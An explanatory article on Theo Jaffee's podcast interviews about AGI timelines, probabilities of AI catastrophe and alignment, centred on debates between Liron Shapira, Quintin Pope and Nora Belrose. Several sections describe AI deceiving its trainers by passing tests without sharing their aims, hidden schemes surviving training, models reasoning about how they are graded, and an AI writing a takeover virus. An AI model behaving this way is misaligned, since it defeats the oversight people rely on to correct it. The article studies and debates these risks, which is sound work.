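# Theo Jaffee's recurring interview questions on AGI timelines and doom

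## Who is Theo Jaffee, and which questions does he keep asking?

Theo Jaffee hosted the *Theo Jaffee Podcast*, a series of long interviews that ran from July 2023 until at least May 2025. Some of his guests expected artificial intelligence to end in disaster, others thought that fear was mistaken, and a few came to talk about genetics or solar power instead. He kept asking the guests who discussed AI how soon machines will match people in all areas, how likely the result is to be a catastrophe, whether engineers can make such machines do what people want, and whether anyone should speed up the work, slow it down or give its products away.

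Jaffee works at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). According to the firm, he studied computer science and economics at the University of Florida and is on leave from the university. Emergent Ventures, a grant programme co-founded by the economist Tyler Cowen, backed his podcast. The programme had raised $60 million and funded more than 200 projects by May 2021, according to George Mason University's *With Emergent Ventures, Tyler Cowen puts money where his mind is* (2021).

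Jaffee is a research partner on a16z's media team and co-hosts MTS, short for "Monitoring the Situation", a round-the-clock livestream on X. It launched on 20 April 2026 with a16z's money, as Axios reported in *Silicon Valley is building its own news-industrial complex* (2026). Jaffee and the a16z partner Erik Torenberg interviewed the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen in the launch-week episode (a16z, *Marc Andreessen*, 2026). The format is very different from an hour or two with one guest. Billot (2026), an editor at UnHerd, complained that MTS added little interpretation to the news and cited a host reading out Tim Cook's Wikipedia entry.

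### What his employer wants from AI law

a16z invests in AI companies, Cognition and TypeSafe AI among them. It also campaigns on AI law, and its position is that governments should police what people do with AI and mostly leave the building of models alone. The firm's head of AI policy, Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares the technology to a hammer: the law punishes a person who hurts someone with one, and lawmakers have written no separate code for making hammers. Perault adds an argument about competition. A large company can put dozens of lawyers and engineers on a complicated rulebook and a startup can't, so rules on model development would protect the companies that are already big.

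The hammer comparison assumes that advanced AI, like a hammer, will still do nothing until somebody uses it. Jaffee's guests disagree about whether it will.

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* fills in the detail. Congress would set the rules for developing models, and states would punish harmful uses within their borders. Developers of the more powerful base models would publish a few basic facts, such as who built the model, when it came out and what period its training data covers. The firm does not dismiss extreme risks: it suggests that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, including help with biological attacks and "the ability to evade human control". But the roadmap contains no licensing scheme and no pause, and it gives the testers no power to stop a release.

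Critics see self-interest here. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026) writes that the firm is spending tens of millions of dollars to influence AI policy and helped launch a $100 million political fund. Johnston also accuses some of the companies it invests in of exploiting legal loopholes or breaking the law.

Jaffee started the podcast before he joined a16z, so the firm's interests are a poor explanation for what he asked in 2023 and 2024. They are more relevant to his later work. Since joining, he has recorded episodes titled "The Case Against an AI Pause" and "AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate", both close to the firm's position. He has also interviewed Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to start the worry about AI catastrophe.

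### The episodes

The *Theo Jaffee Podcast* has 21 listed episodes. Nineteen are numbered, and they are followed by two unnumbered conversations, with Alok Singh and Luke Drago, from spring 2025. The first eighteen came out between 29 July 2023 and 11 July 2024, according to Apple Podcasts and the podcast directory Chartable.

Six of those eighteen look to have been mainly about AI:

- Carlos de la Guardia (August 2023), an independent researcher who wants to build machines that create knowledge as people do
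- Zvi Mowshowitz (August 2023), a former professional card player and trader who writes a blog about AI
- Quintin Pope (October 2023), a machine learning researcher who stands out in his field for optimism
- Nora Belrose (November 2023), then head of interpretability at the research group EleutherAI, and another optimist
- Liron Shapira (December 2023), an entrepreneur who thinks AI may well kill everyone, and who later started a show called *Doom Debates*
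- Perry Metzger (May 2024), a computer scientist who chairs the Alliance for the Future, a lobbying group that he co-founded

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2023) probably belongs with them, since he was then on leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

In other episodes, AI was one subject among several. Rohit Krishnan, an investor and essayist, discussed it in the last part of his interview. Paul Buchheit, who created Gmail, spent about six minutes on AI risk, centralisation and open-sourcing. The economist Robin Hanson spent roughly eleven minutes out of two hours on AI, and Alec Stapp, who co-runs a think tank on technological progress, spent a little over three minutes. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the prediction market Manifold, discussed the arrival of AGI in a single two-minute chapter of an episode he shared with his colleague Stephen Grugett.

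The remaining guests came mostly for other reasons: Greg Fodor (virtual reality), Razib Khan (genetics), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Bryan Caplan (a book of essays on non-conformism), Nick Simmons (the computing platform Urbit) and Casey Handmer, whose hour-long episode on solar power and space has no chapter on AI.

### The questions, and the words they need

Nearly the whole set comes up in the Shapira interview, which Shapira later published in full as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*

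Much of it concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. People set the threshold in different places. De la Guardia looks for a machine that can create knowledge, while Shapira looks for one that would make a better chief executive than a human. A *timeline* is a person's forecast of when AGI will arrive, so two people's timelines may differ only because they define AGI differently. When Shapira mentioned that Elon Musk expected AGI in three years, Jaffee questioned Musk's record as a forecaster, saying Musk had been predicting self-driving cars "next year every year for the last ten years". He asked Chen what a short timeline would change about Manifund, Chen's grant programme.

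*P(doom)* is a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. Jaffee asked Shapira for his figure and how rigorous his method was, after quoting the physicist David Deutsch's jibe that the method amounts to picking a number between zero and one. The figure means little without a date. Shapira's answer covered the period up to 2040, so Jaffee also asked about 2100.

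He then suggested that intuitions about doom may run too high, because people have survived about eighty years with nuclear weapons, even if the chance of disaster was one to five per cent a year. The arithmetic supports him only at the upper end of that range. At one per cent a year, the chance of surviving eighty years is about 45 per cent (0.99 to the power of 80). That is close to a coin flip, so survival proves very little, as Shapira replied. At five per cent, the chance falls below 2 per cent, and survival would be good evidence that the estimate was too high.

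*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. When Jaffee was recording, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and further training pushes the first model towards answers that should score well. Jaffee told Shapira that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, seemed "pretty aligned to me", but he wanted to know whether such methods would stop working once an AI is much cleverer than the people rating it.

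That worry rests on *foom*, a very fast rise in an AI's abilities as it improves itself. An AI that is good at AI research designs a version that is even better at it, and so on until it reaches *superintelligence*, far beyond people at nearly all intellectual work. Jaffee asked Shapira whether humans are fooming already, and why machines should face no obstacles to self-improvement when brains do.

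*Scaling* means improving models by using more computing power, more data and more parameters, which are the adjustable numbers inside a model. It produced the GPT models, which learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge body of mostly human writing. AlphaZero, a system from the AI company DeepMind, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, with winning as its only aim. Much of the early writing about AI catastrophe imagined a system closer to AlphaZero, one that relentlessly pursues a goal. In one of his better questions, Jaffee asked Shapira whether the success of GPT had changed his estimate of the danger or whether "the endpoint remains the same", and mentioned that he had asked Mowshowitz too.

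The last group of questions is political. An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run; people often loosely call it open source. *Accelerationism*, or e/acc, is the view that AI and other technology should advance as fast as possible. Its supporters call their opponents "decels", a word Jaffee used as a chapter heading with Metzger. D/acc is a position between the two, proposed by Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It calls for speeding up defensive technologies in particular. Jaffee interviewed Shapira just after Buterin's essay on d/acc came out, and asked how well its list of defences would apply to AI. He also asked whether plans to slow AI down, by leaving it to a trusted few, would concentrate too much power.

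In the table, T means that in the Shapira transcript Jaffee asks the question or recalls discussing it with an earlier guest. H means that the subject appears in a chapter heading, which is weaker evidence because it doesn't give the question's wording. A blank means only that neither kind of evidence confirms the question.

| Guest | Catastrophe | Timelines | Alignment | GPT or AlphaZero | Openness, speed and control |
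|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mowshowitz | T | | | T | |
| Krishnan | H | | | | |
| Pope | | | T | | |
| Belrose | | | T | | |
| Shapira | T | H | T | T | T |
| Buchheit | H | | | | H |
| Hanson | H | | | | |
| Metzger | H | | | | H |
| Chen | | H | | | |
| Stapp | | | H | | |

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known AI pessimist, was not a guest on any of the first eighteen episodes, but Jaffee kept bringing him up. Three of Metzger's chapters have Yudkowsky's name in the heading. Jaffee also asked Shapira why his P(doom) was lower than Yudkowsky's, which assumptions he trusted less, and whether the two had any concrete disagreement.

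### Carrying arguments from guest to guest

Jaffee's most useful habit is asking guests about ideas from earlier interviews. He and Mowshowitz discussed why superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, rated AI risk so low. Four months later, in the tenth episode, he asked Shapira whether the superforecasters' view had influenced his own. Shapira had heard the earlier episode and answered partly with Mowshowitz's arguments.

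In an exchange about deception, Shapira worried that a very capable AI might learn to pass its makers' tests without wanting what they want. Jaffee replied with a point from his episodes with Pope and Belrose about gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to reduce error. Because it adjusts all of them, he argued, an AI has nowhere to hide a scheme. Shapira, who had already debated Pope himself, said that he could argue that side convincingly but still didn't believe it. He compared it to behaviourism, an old school of psychology that explained people by their trained responses, and then asked what the question had been.

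When Jaffee restated the question, he changed it, asking instead for empirical evidence that today's alignment methods will fail on much more intelligent systems. This was a fair question, and he had earlier pressed Shapira in the same way on the claim that a tiny change could turn a safe system into a lethal one. Shapira conceded that asking for empirical evidence limited what he could offer, and argued from logic instead. But neither man returned to whether a scheme could survive gradient descent. The weakness of Jaffee's method is that the people whose arguments he raises, in this case Pope and Belrose, aren't there to notice when those arguments go unanswered.

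## How likely do his guests think catastrophe is, and how soon do they expect AGI?

In December 2023 Shapira told Jaffee that his P(doom) was 50 per cent by 2040, and that people could also call it 10 to 90 per cent. His figure for 2060 was about 60 per cent, perhaps 70, but no higher, because he thought there was a good chance he didn't know what he was talking about. He had no answer for dates beyond 2060. He said that if the world got that far without a foom, something in his assumptions was probably wrong, and the figure might start to fall.

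In these estimates, most of the risk comes before 2040. They imply a 50 per cent chance of doom by 2040 and a 60 to 70 per cent chance by 2060. If humanity gets past 2040, the chance of doom over the next two decades is therefore 20 to 40 per cent.

Shapira gave both a single probability of doom and a range. Someone deciding whether to save for retirement or have a fourth child, both of which he talked about, needs a single number to weigh the outcomes. The range shows how much the futures he imagines differ, from one where governments coordinate to stop AI to one where everyone accelerates until an AI "fooms", or rapidly improves itself. Suppose he thought these two futures were equally likely, with a 10 per cent chance of doom in the first and 90 per cent in the second. His single number would then be 50 per cent (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9).

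Jaffee put Yudkowsky's estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 99.5 per cent. Shapira took this to assume that Yudkowsky's theory of AI is right, and thought even Yudkowsky would subtract a point or two in case the theory is nonsense. Shapira subtracted much more because he rated his own understanding at an undergraduate level. He also expected that learning more would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. By rationalist standards this is a mistake, since anyone who can predict which way their estimate will move should move it now. Shapira acknowledged this but kept his estimate at 50 per cent.

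David Deutsch complained that people make these numbers up. Shapira replied that starting with a very low figure and raising it can give a rough order of magnitude. Most people would agree that there is at least a 0.01 per cent chance that foom is real, and would probably say that figure is too low. As it rises, at some point they stop calling it too low. This is a decent reply to someone who thinks the risk is negligible, but it gives no reason to prefer 50 per cent to 10, and Shapira was content to accept Vitalik Buterin's estimate of 10.

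Shapira later accepted any double-digit figure in *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026) and called 3 per cent and 0.01 per cent indefensible. He then admitted that he says 50 to express how overconfident he finds the 0.01 per cent camp. Deutsch could fairly reply that a number chosen to show disagreement with other people is only partly an estimate.

### Eighty years with the bomb

Jaffee's nuclear comparison can be extended to test different estimates of annual risk. Eighty years of survival are about 27 times more likely at a risk of 1 per cent a year than at 5 per cent, so anyone who once thought the two rates equally plausible should now think the higher one very unlikely. Survival is much weaker evidence for choosing between low estimates, because its probability at 0.1 per cent a year is 92 per cent, only about twice the figure for 1 per cent.

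The eighty years are therefore consistent with a 1 per cent yearly risk, which Shapira defended by citing near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. But he also put the risk of nuclear doom over the rest of the century at 15 to 20 per cent, which works out at 0.2 or 0.3 per cent a year. An independent 1 per cent risk each year until 2100 would add up to about 54 per cent. He said the risks in different years may be correlated. If nobody knows whether the world is fairly safe or very unsafe, long survival is more likely than the average yearly risk suggests. This makes his two estimates easier to reconcile, but they are still only loosely consistent.

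The comparison also fits AI poorly, because people have lived with nuclear weapons for eighty years but have never lived with superintelligence. Shapira said he updates his view slightly whenever AI learns to do something new and doesn't foom. He would update it a lot only if an AI became a better general problem solver than a human and still didn't foom. That is reasonable given his theory, but it means almost no evidence can count heavily against his forecast until such an AI exists.

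### The superforecasters

Jaffee's stronger challenge was that Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had lowered his P(doom) from 33 to 20 per cent, partly because superforecasters thought AI catastrophe unlikely. Their forecasts came from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The economist Ezra Karger, who helped organise the tournament, described it to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

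The organisers spent about six months on definitions, and the one for an AI-caused existential catastrophe ran to three pages. They asked more than a hundred experts and superforecasters for probabilities, and had them debate and look for a consensus. The experts gave a 6 per cent chance that humans go extinct from any cause by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 1 per cent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the experts gave 20 per cent and the superforecasters 9 per cent. Karger said he thought AI experts had also given 6 per cent for extinction caused by AI alone, and superforecasters 1 per cent. The superforecasters' figure for AI is unlikely to have been higher than that, because their 1 per cent for extinction from any cause includes AI.

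By Shapira's account, Mowshowitz dismissed these results because the forecasters had poor incentives, hadn't studied the logic of the problem, and dismissed it too easily. Shapira added that the tournament came before the excitement over ChatGPT, and that forecasters who rely on base rates (how often similar things have happened before) may do badly with something new. He also doubted that superforecasters would have foreseen the crypto crash, though he conceded that nobody had asked them. He still lowered his own estimate by a few points. Jaffee replied that the outlook hadn't become gloomier in the four months since he spoke to Mowshowitz, and that prediction markets still gave much lower odds than Shapira did.

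A follow-up study partly answers Mowshowitz, because lack of effort can't explain its sceptics' views. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that it brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical, who each spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. The worried group put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25 per cent and the sceptics put it at 0.1 per cent. They came to understand each other's arguments but barely changed their estimates. The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the disagreement, and the best question they found would be expected to close about one point of the 25-point gap.

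The two groups agreed on more than their headline figures suggest, and much of their disagreement is about timing. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI will outperform people in at least 95 per cent of economically relevant areas by 2100. For the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including the loss of half the population, the worried group put the risk at 40 per cent and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent.

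Experts who worry more about AI may also have a better record of predicting its progress. Scott Aaronson, in *My podcast with Dan Faggella* (2024), remarked on "at least some correlation" between how worried experts were and how well they had predicted the AI of the day. This is a weak reason to listen to the worried, because people who expect fast progress will tend to predict well when progress is fast and will also tend to worry more, whether or not the worry is sound. The sceptics in Karger's study already expected AI to overtake people this century, and still gave extinction one chance in a thousand. If AI overtakes people in 2030 instead of 2070, the sceptics were wrong about the date and there are forty more years in which something could go wrong, but it doesn't follow that AI will kill anyone.

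Karger cautions that most of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from questions whose true probability lies between 20 and 80 per cent, and that nobody knows how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. This caution applies to both sides, and better forecasters won't easily fix the problem. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported a start-up founder's claim that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. To make money that fast, the AI needed questions that resolve quickly, which questions about human extinction do not.

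### What the other guests' numbers measure

Lists of P(doom) figures tend not to show what each person was estimating. Astral Codex Ten (2023) published a list ranging from 2 per cent for Aaronson to more than 90 per cent for Yudkowsky, and noted that one of the figures was an answer to a related question only.

Aaronson had written that he might accept a 2 per cent risk of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this for his P(doom), and Mowshowitz asked him why it was "merely" 2 per cent. Aaronson then gave an actual estimate, also about 2 per cent, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023). Quintin Pope has given two figures, one in the October 2023 debate that Shapira published as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* and a lower one in Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* (2024). The figure for Dwarkesh Patel, from the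 show notes of the Limitless Podcast (2025), covers only the arrival of AGI.

| Guest | When | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | March 2023 | about 2% | the race to build generative AI plays a central part in human extinction |
| Pope | October 2023 | 4% | P(doom), with no date |
| Shapira | December 2023 | 50% | doom by 2040 |
| Pope | February 2024 | under 1% | "pure AI doom", with no date |
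| Patel | 2025 | 60% | AGI by 2040 |

Pope may not have changed his mind between October and February, since "pure AI doom" sounds narrower than P(doom). His comments to Oregon State University suggest what the narrower term leaves out. He worried less about AI becoming malicious than about what people would do with it: tighter censorship, too few people controlling the technology, and a "values lock-in" that halts social progress.

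Aaronson's 2 per cent uses a narrow definition too. He thought existential catastrophe from all causes in the coming century was far more likely, and he expected AI to have some part in any such disaster because it will have some part in everything. He imagined the survivors still arguing over how much AI was to blame. Under a looser definition, his same beliefs would give a much higher P(doom). He also thought the AI race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity.

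Aaronson has since moved closer to Yudkowsky's view, though he hasn't given a new number. His *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) discusses the book of that name by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He was still far less confident of doom than they were and suspected they had overlooked practical bottlenecks, but he wanted governments to become more cautious.

Mowshowitz calls his own figure a ballpark, according to Shapira. His recent interviews suggest that AGI wouldn't necessarily be safer if it arrived later. He discussed longer timelines on The Cognitive Revolution in *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, and returned in 2026 for *Pick Your Poison*, where he argued that modest prudence may not be enough to make AGI safe.

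### Musk's three years

The three years Elon Musk gave for AGI, counted from late 2023, have passed. AGI hasn't arrived by Shapira's test, which is whether a machine would make a better chief executive than a human. Shapira pointed out in 2026 that nobody can tell an AI to make a billion dollars and then leave it to do so. Musk had also been wrong in 2014, when he forecast AGI by 2019. In the Jaffee interview, Shapira recalled that the forecasting site Metaculus had brought its AGI date forward to about 2025, which has also passed.

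Jaffee's view that Musk tends to be right in the long run, but later than he says, seems to have held up so far. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to the Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Shane Legg, another co-founder, gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November. The name suggests a lower bar than Hassabis's, which is the full range of human cognitive abilities. Both men help build the technology, so they know it well but also have reasons to promote it. Their dates are close to 2029, the date the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave long ago.

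Pope, though an optimist, also had a short timeline. In October 2023 he thought something that could fairly be called superintelligence might be five years away, though he expected gradual progress and no foom. He told Shapira that by then AI might be like the best programmer in every language, and also fast and cheap. With two years of that estimate left, AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs.

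Shapira told Jaffee he would accept that the world was safe for a couple of decades if AI progress really needed data centres a thousand times bigger, or ideally a million times. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said something about the size of data centres holding AI back. But Shapira suspected that one existing data centre might be plenty for somebody with the right program.

Patel's forecast depends on the same question. He told the Limitless Podcast that the computing power used to train the best models had grown about fourfold a year for a decade, and that this was the main reason they had improved. He argued that this growth can't continue past 2030 because companies will run short of energy, advanced chip factories and money, since training would take too large a share of the economy. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, further progress will have to come from something other than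 rapid growth in computing power.

It may have found one already. In 2025, Patel saw signs that simply making models bigger was bringing smaller gains, and gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as a disappointing example. Having a model attempt mathematics and coding problems itself, instead of only learning from text on the internet, did seem to work. This is bad news for anyone who hoped that a shortage of data centres would buy time, since a new method can improve models when extra size no longer does. But it isn't quite the single data centre Shapira fears, because every attempt at a problem means running the model. That takes computing power too, so a shortage could still slow progress.

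### Room above human intelligence

Foom requires room above human intelligence, and Shapira argued that there is a great deal of it and that the way up is short. For the first claim, he pointed to AIXI, a theoretical agent that draws the best possible conclusions from its evidence and always picks the best action. No real computer could run it, but it shows how high the theoretical limit of intelligence is. He also said that people miss ideas they are able to understand. For example, a patient teacher could have explained relativity to somebody in 1800, but physicists took another century to discover it.

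Robin Hanson may reject this first step. Shapira told Pope that he thought Hanson saw no evidence that anything could be much cleverer than an individual human. Pope accepted that much cleverer things are possible but called AIXI a red herring. He said that a program that could outmanoeuvre humanity probably exists among all possible programs, but that nobody knows how to find it and nobody will stumble on it. This is a good objection, because even if much greater intelligence is possible, it may be very hard to build.

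Shapira bases his case for a short path to AGI on evolution. The human genome is small, and our ancestors were only a few steps from the other apes. He told Jaffee that heads might have kept growing if birth canals had been wider and brains had used less energy. Some of what Patel told the Limitless Podcast supports this. In rats, a brain twice the size has fewer than twice the neurons, while in primates the number of neurons grows in proportion to brain size, so our ancestors may have evolved a design that scales up well.

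But a short recipe can take a very long search to find. Patel cited estimates that evolution used about 10^40 operations to produce the human brain, while a brain uses about 10^24 as it grows up. AGI is far away if building it is like repeating evolution, but the labs already have more than enough computing power if it is like raising a child. Patel left the question open, though he noted that a model in training picks up chemistry, coding and mathematics much as a young person does, which favours Shapira. But today's models need vastly more data than a child does, so something in the recipe is still missing.

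Shapira and Pope argued over Einstein in 2023. Shapira thought that a few intuitions about physics and a lot of hard reasoning could produce one breakthrough after another. Pope thought Einstein had relied heavily on what earlier physicists had learned about the form of physical laws, and that reasoning takes nobody very far from their data. Hassabis has proposed a relevant test, which is to train an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity. Success would count against Pope's view, but less than it might seem, because the AI would have all the physics of 1911 to learn from.

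### Shapira's figures in 2026

By the summer of 2026 Shapira still gave a 50 per cent chance of doom, but by 2050 instead of 2040, and a 40 per cent chance by the early 2030s. His figure for 2040 must therefore have been between 40 and 50 per cent, no higher than the one he gave Jaffee. AI had advanced a great deal since that interview, but he had already expected fast progress.

He also defined doom as the permanent loss of more than 99 per cent of the value the future could have held. This includes outcomes where some people survive, so his figure covers more than extinction, which is what Aaronson and the 2022 tournament asked about.

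He gave foom a 10 per cent chance within the next year, or maybe two. He had told Jaffee that GPT-5 might be dangerous enough to start one, and OpenAI has since gone well past GPT-5. If 2028 comes without a foom, that will be only weak evidence against his forecast, since he gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance. The early 2030s will be a better test, though even then he gives survival a 60 per cent chance.

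## Do his guests think alignment is hard?

Quintin Pope thought in October 2023, the month of his episode with Jaffee, that alignment had "been basically solved". He said so in his debate with Shapira, and credited RLHF and training models to imitate human examples. Shapira believes RLHF works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, so it will fail on an AI much smarter than they are.

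Pope allowed that the methods of 2023 might need to change for later systems. He compared alignment to car suspension. A 1960s suspension would probably do badly in a modern high-performance car, but engineers understand how suspension works and can build a better one. Alignment methods had kept up with AI's abilities so far, and he saw no reason to expect a jump big enough to break them all. He thought current methods would work imperfectly on superintelligence, but well enough to avoid human extinction. OpenAI was less confident and had set up a project to find something better than RLHF for superintelligence.

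### Full access to the network

Pope and Belrose set out their case in the essay "AI is easy to control", published a few days before Jaffee interviewed Shapira. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects future AI to learn more like brains do, quotes the essay at length in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (December 2023).

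The essay compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on role models, rewards and punishments. Children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents want, yet most grow into fairly decent adults. AI developers can read and change every parameter, and gradient descent calculates which changes will produce the behaviour they want. They can also put an AI in a simulated situation, reset its memory and repeat the experiment exactly, which no psychologist can do with a person.

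Pope and Belrose call such systems "white boxes". Nate Soares objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the parameters is very different from understanding them. Byrnes gave the example of an aeroplane that pitches left in thin air. Its designers can probably soon explain why, but it might take decades to explain why a language model wrote "apple" and not "banana". Pope replied to Soares that white-box methods control a system better because they adjust its parameters directly, which doesn't require understanding how it works inside. This is a good answer to Soares, but it means that control depends on how people score the AI's behaviour, because gradient descent will be very good at producing whatever they reward, even if it is the wrong thing.

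The essay also contains the argument Jaffee put to Shapira, that training would remove an AI's secret plan to kill people. The plan would take up some of the AI's parameters, and gradient descent would repurpose them to improve performance. This argument works against a plan that adds nothing to the AI's score, but it is weaker if the plan helps, because an AI that behaves well only to pass its tests can score as highly as one that is sincere. Byrnes points out that people can keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning erasing it. He suspects the brain learns by a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example is more of a warning about brain-like AI than about GPT-4. Belrose answered that the essay's arguments apply to any AI whose developers can adjust its parameters by gradient descent.

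Belrose has also criticized the counting argument, a common reason for expecting AI to scheme. According to this argument, there are more possible schemers than well-behaved AIs, because a schemer could have almost any final goal while a well-behaved AI must have a harmless one. Belrose replies that there is no justification for treating all these possibilities as equally likely. That is right, because training reliably produces programs that write English even though far more possible programs write gibberish. The reply removes one reason to expect schemers, though it doesn't show that they will be rare.

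### A clever student with a dim teacher

When Jaffee said that GPT-4 seemed aligned, Shapira mostly agreed. He reasoned that an expert could still look at GPT-4's output and know better, so human feedback was good and RLHF worked. Jaffee argued that a user who tricks GPT-4 into saying something rude has only made it follow instructions. Shapira answered that OpenAI had tried to prevent such tricks and failed, which he took as a sign of how hard alignment would become. Jaffee was right that this failure is mild, but it shows that even in 2023 training hadn't fully produced the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

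Shapira expects serious trouble once an AI's plans are too clever for people to judge. In his debate with Pope, he imagined a future GPT asking a person whether to put a certain string of DNA into an organism. The person sees nothing wrong and approves, and two days later everybody dies. He told Jaffee that people would end up training a "superhuman test-passing engine", like a bright student who passes a dim teacher's tests without learning the subject. Jaffee called this *deceptive alignment*, the technical name for an AI behaving well in training without sharing its makers' aims. Shapira thought the name made it sound as if something extra had to go wrong, when the AI only has to learn what gets good marks.

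Pope asked where the imagined AI's skill with DNA would have come from. He told Shapira that an AI can't learn to write moving poetry unless something in its training separates moving poems from dull ones. That might be human ratings, or an experiment to see which poems make people cry. Either way, people can understand the difference and use it to guide the AI. This is a strong reply, because Shapira then has to explain how an AI's abilities could go beyond the feedback that produced them. But data that are good enough to train an ability may not be enough to make the AI safe. A laboratory could find out fairly quickly whether a redesigned bacterium makes the right protein, but a harm that takes ten years to appear would provide no feedback in time.

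Shapira also thinks a small change could make a helpful AI lethal, because the machinery for achieving goals is enormous but the goal may be only a few sentences of English. When Jaffee asked what somebody would have to type, Shapira said it hardly mattered. He said that a clever enough AI, if asked for a program that makes money, could write a virus that takes over other people's computers.

Pope told AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research, that a method for aligning an AI to an arbitrary goal may not exist. Today's AI agents partly support both men's views. A user can set an agent to work on almost any software task with a few sentences, but the agent keeps the habits it learned in training.

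### Is a plan easier to check than to make?

Jaffee suggested that people might be able to review plans they could never have come up with. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve but a minute to check. Shapira accepted that some scientific problems work the same way, such as predicting how a protein folds. But he didn't think this carried over to the world at large, where even saying what you want is difficult. If you had to judge whether a hundred lines of very complicated AI-written code looked right, you might read it and say "I think so".

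Jaffee argued that people can often verify code they couldn't write. Shapira replied that people could insist on code with properties they know how to check, but would then give up much of what the AI can do. Jaffee called this the trade-off between safe and useful, which describes the problem better than either man's starting position.

Jaffee's point holds best in mathematics. Mathematicians can write out a proof for Lean, a program that checks every step, so people can know the proof is correct even if they couldn't have found it themselves. They still have to confirm that Lean checked the statement they care about, but a mathematical statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

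No tool can check whether a plan to make AI safe is any good in the way Lean can check a mathematical proof. This matters because one strategy for making powerful AI safe is to have AI do the research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before revising their scores, and the benchmark used only judgements they were strongly confident in. On these 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for an experienced human. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40 and 60 per cent nineteen times out of twenty, so the model barely did better than guesswork.

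The human score is also awkward for Jaffee. Even after discussion, and with the doubtful cases removed, an experienced researcher would disagree with the consensus on almost one pair in four. People might score higher with more time. A reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. The same reader noted that the model had used little computing power and apparently couldn't search the web.

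AI doesn't yet routinely produce research ideas too good for people to judge. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared papers people published in 2026 with more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents that had read the literature of various research areas up to 2025. Experts who didn't know which were which rated the AI proposals closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind in likely success. Work like this could have come from Shapira's test-passing student, or from an honest one who writes better than he thinks. But the experts could see the difference, so in this case the teacher can still grade the work.

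### Asking for evidence

When Jaffee asked for empirical evidence that current methods will fail, Shapira offered little. His best example was the Moon landing. Humans didn't evolve to launch rockets, yet they reached the Moon, so an AI might also do things far outside its training. According to Shapira, Pope answered that physics textbooks had trained people in the necessary mechanics. That explains how engineers in the 1960s knew the physics, but not how people first worked it out.

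Shapira was also sceptical of *debate*, a proposal to have two AIs argue so that a human can judge between them. He said clever people in the technology industry had failed for years to settle whether blockchains were useful for anything except cryptocurrency. His example is a single argument that he took part in and thinks he won, so it is weak evidence about a method that researchers could test directly.

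There is better evidence now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning includes thoughts about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI also cautions that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Shapira can fairly say that models now think about how they are tested as well as about the task. Pope could reply that thinking about grading doesn't prove a hidden aim, and that developers could read these thoughts because the model wrote them down.

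### Does kind text make a kind AI?

Jaffee asked whether an AI trained on text full of kindness and friendship would be kind, since all it does is approximate that text. Shapira replied that evolution was cut-throat and still produced Scott Alexander, who had recently donated a kidney. He argued that a training process doesn't pass its character directly to what it produces. Jaffee asked whether it wasn't good news that a brutal process had produced kind people. Shapira agreed that kind AIs were possible and said he was only objecting to the inference from kind text to a kind AI. His objection is weaker for language models, because they learn by imitating text, while evolution doesn't work by imitation. He made a stronger point when he added that a nice person can still trample a lot of ants on the way to do something nice.

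Pessimists also use evolution to argue that training won't produce the goals its designers want. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people later invented contraception. Soares imagines somebody who breeds squirrels to reproduce and takes their success as a sign that smarter squirrels wouldn't invent contraception.

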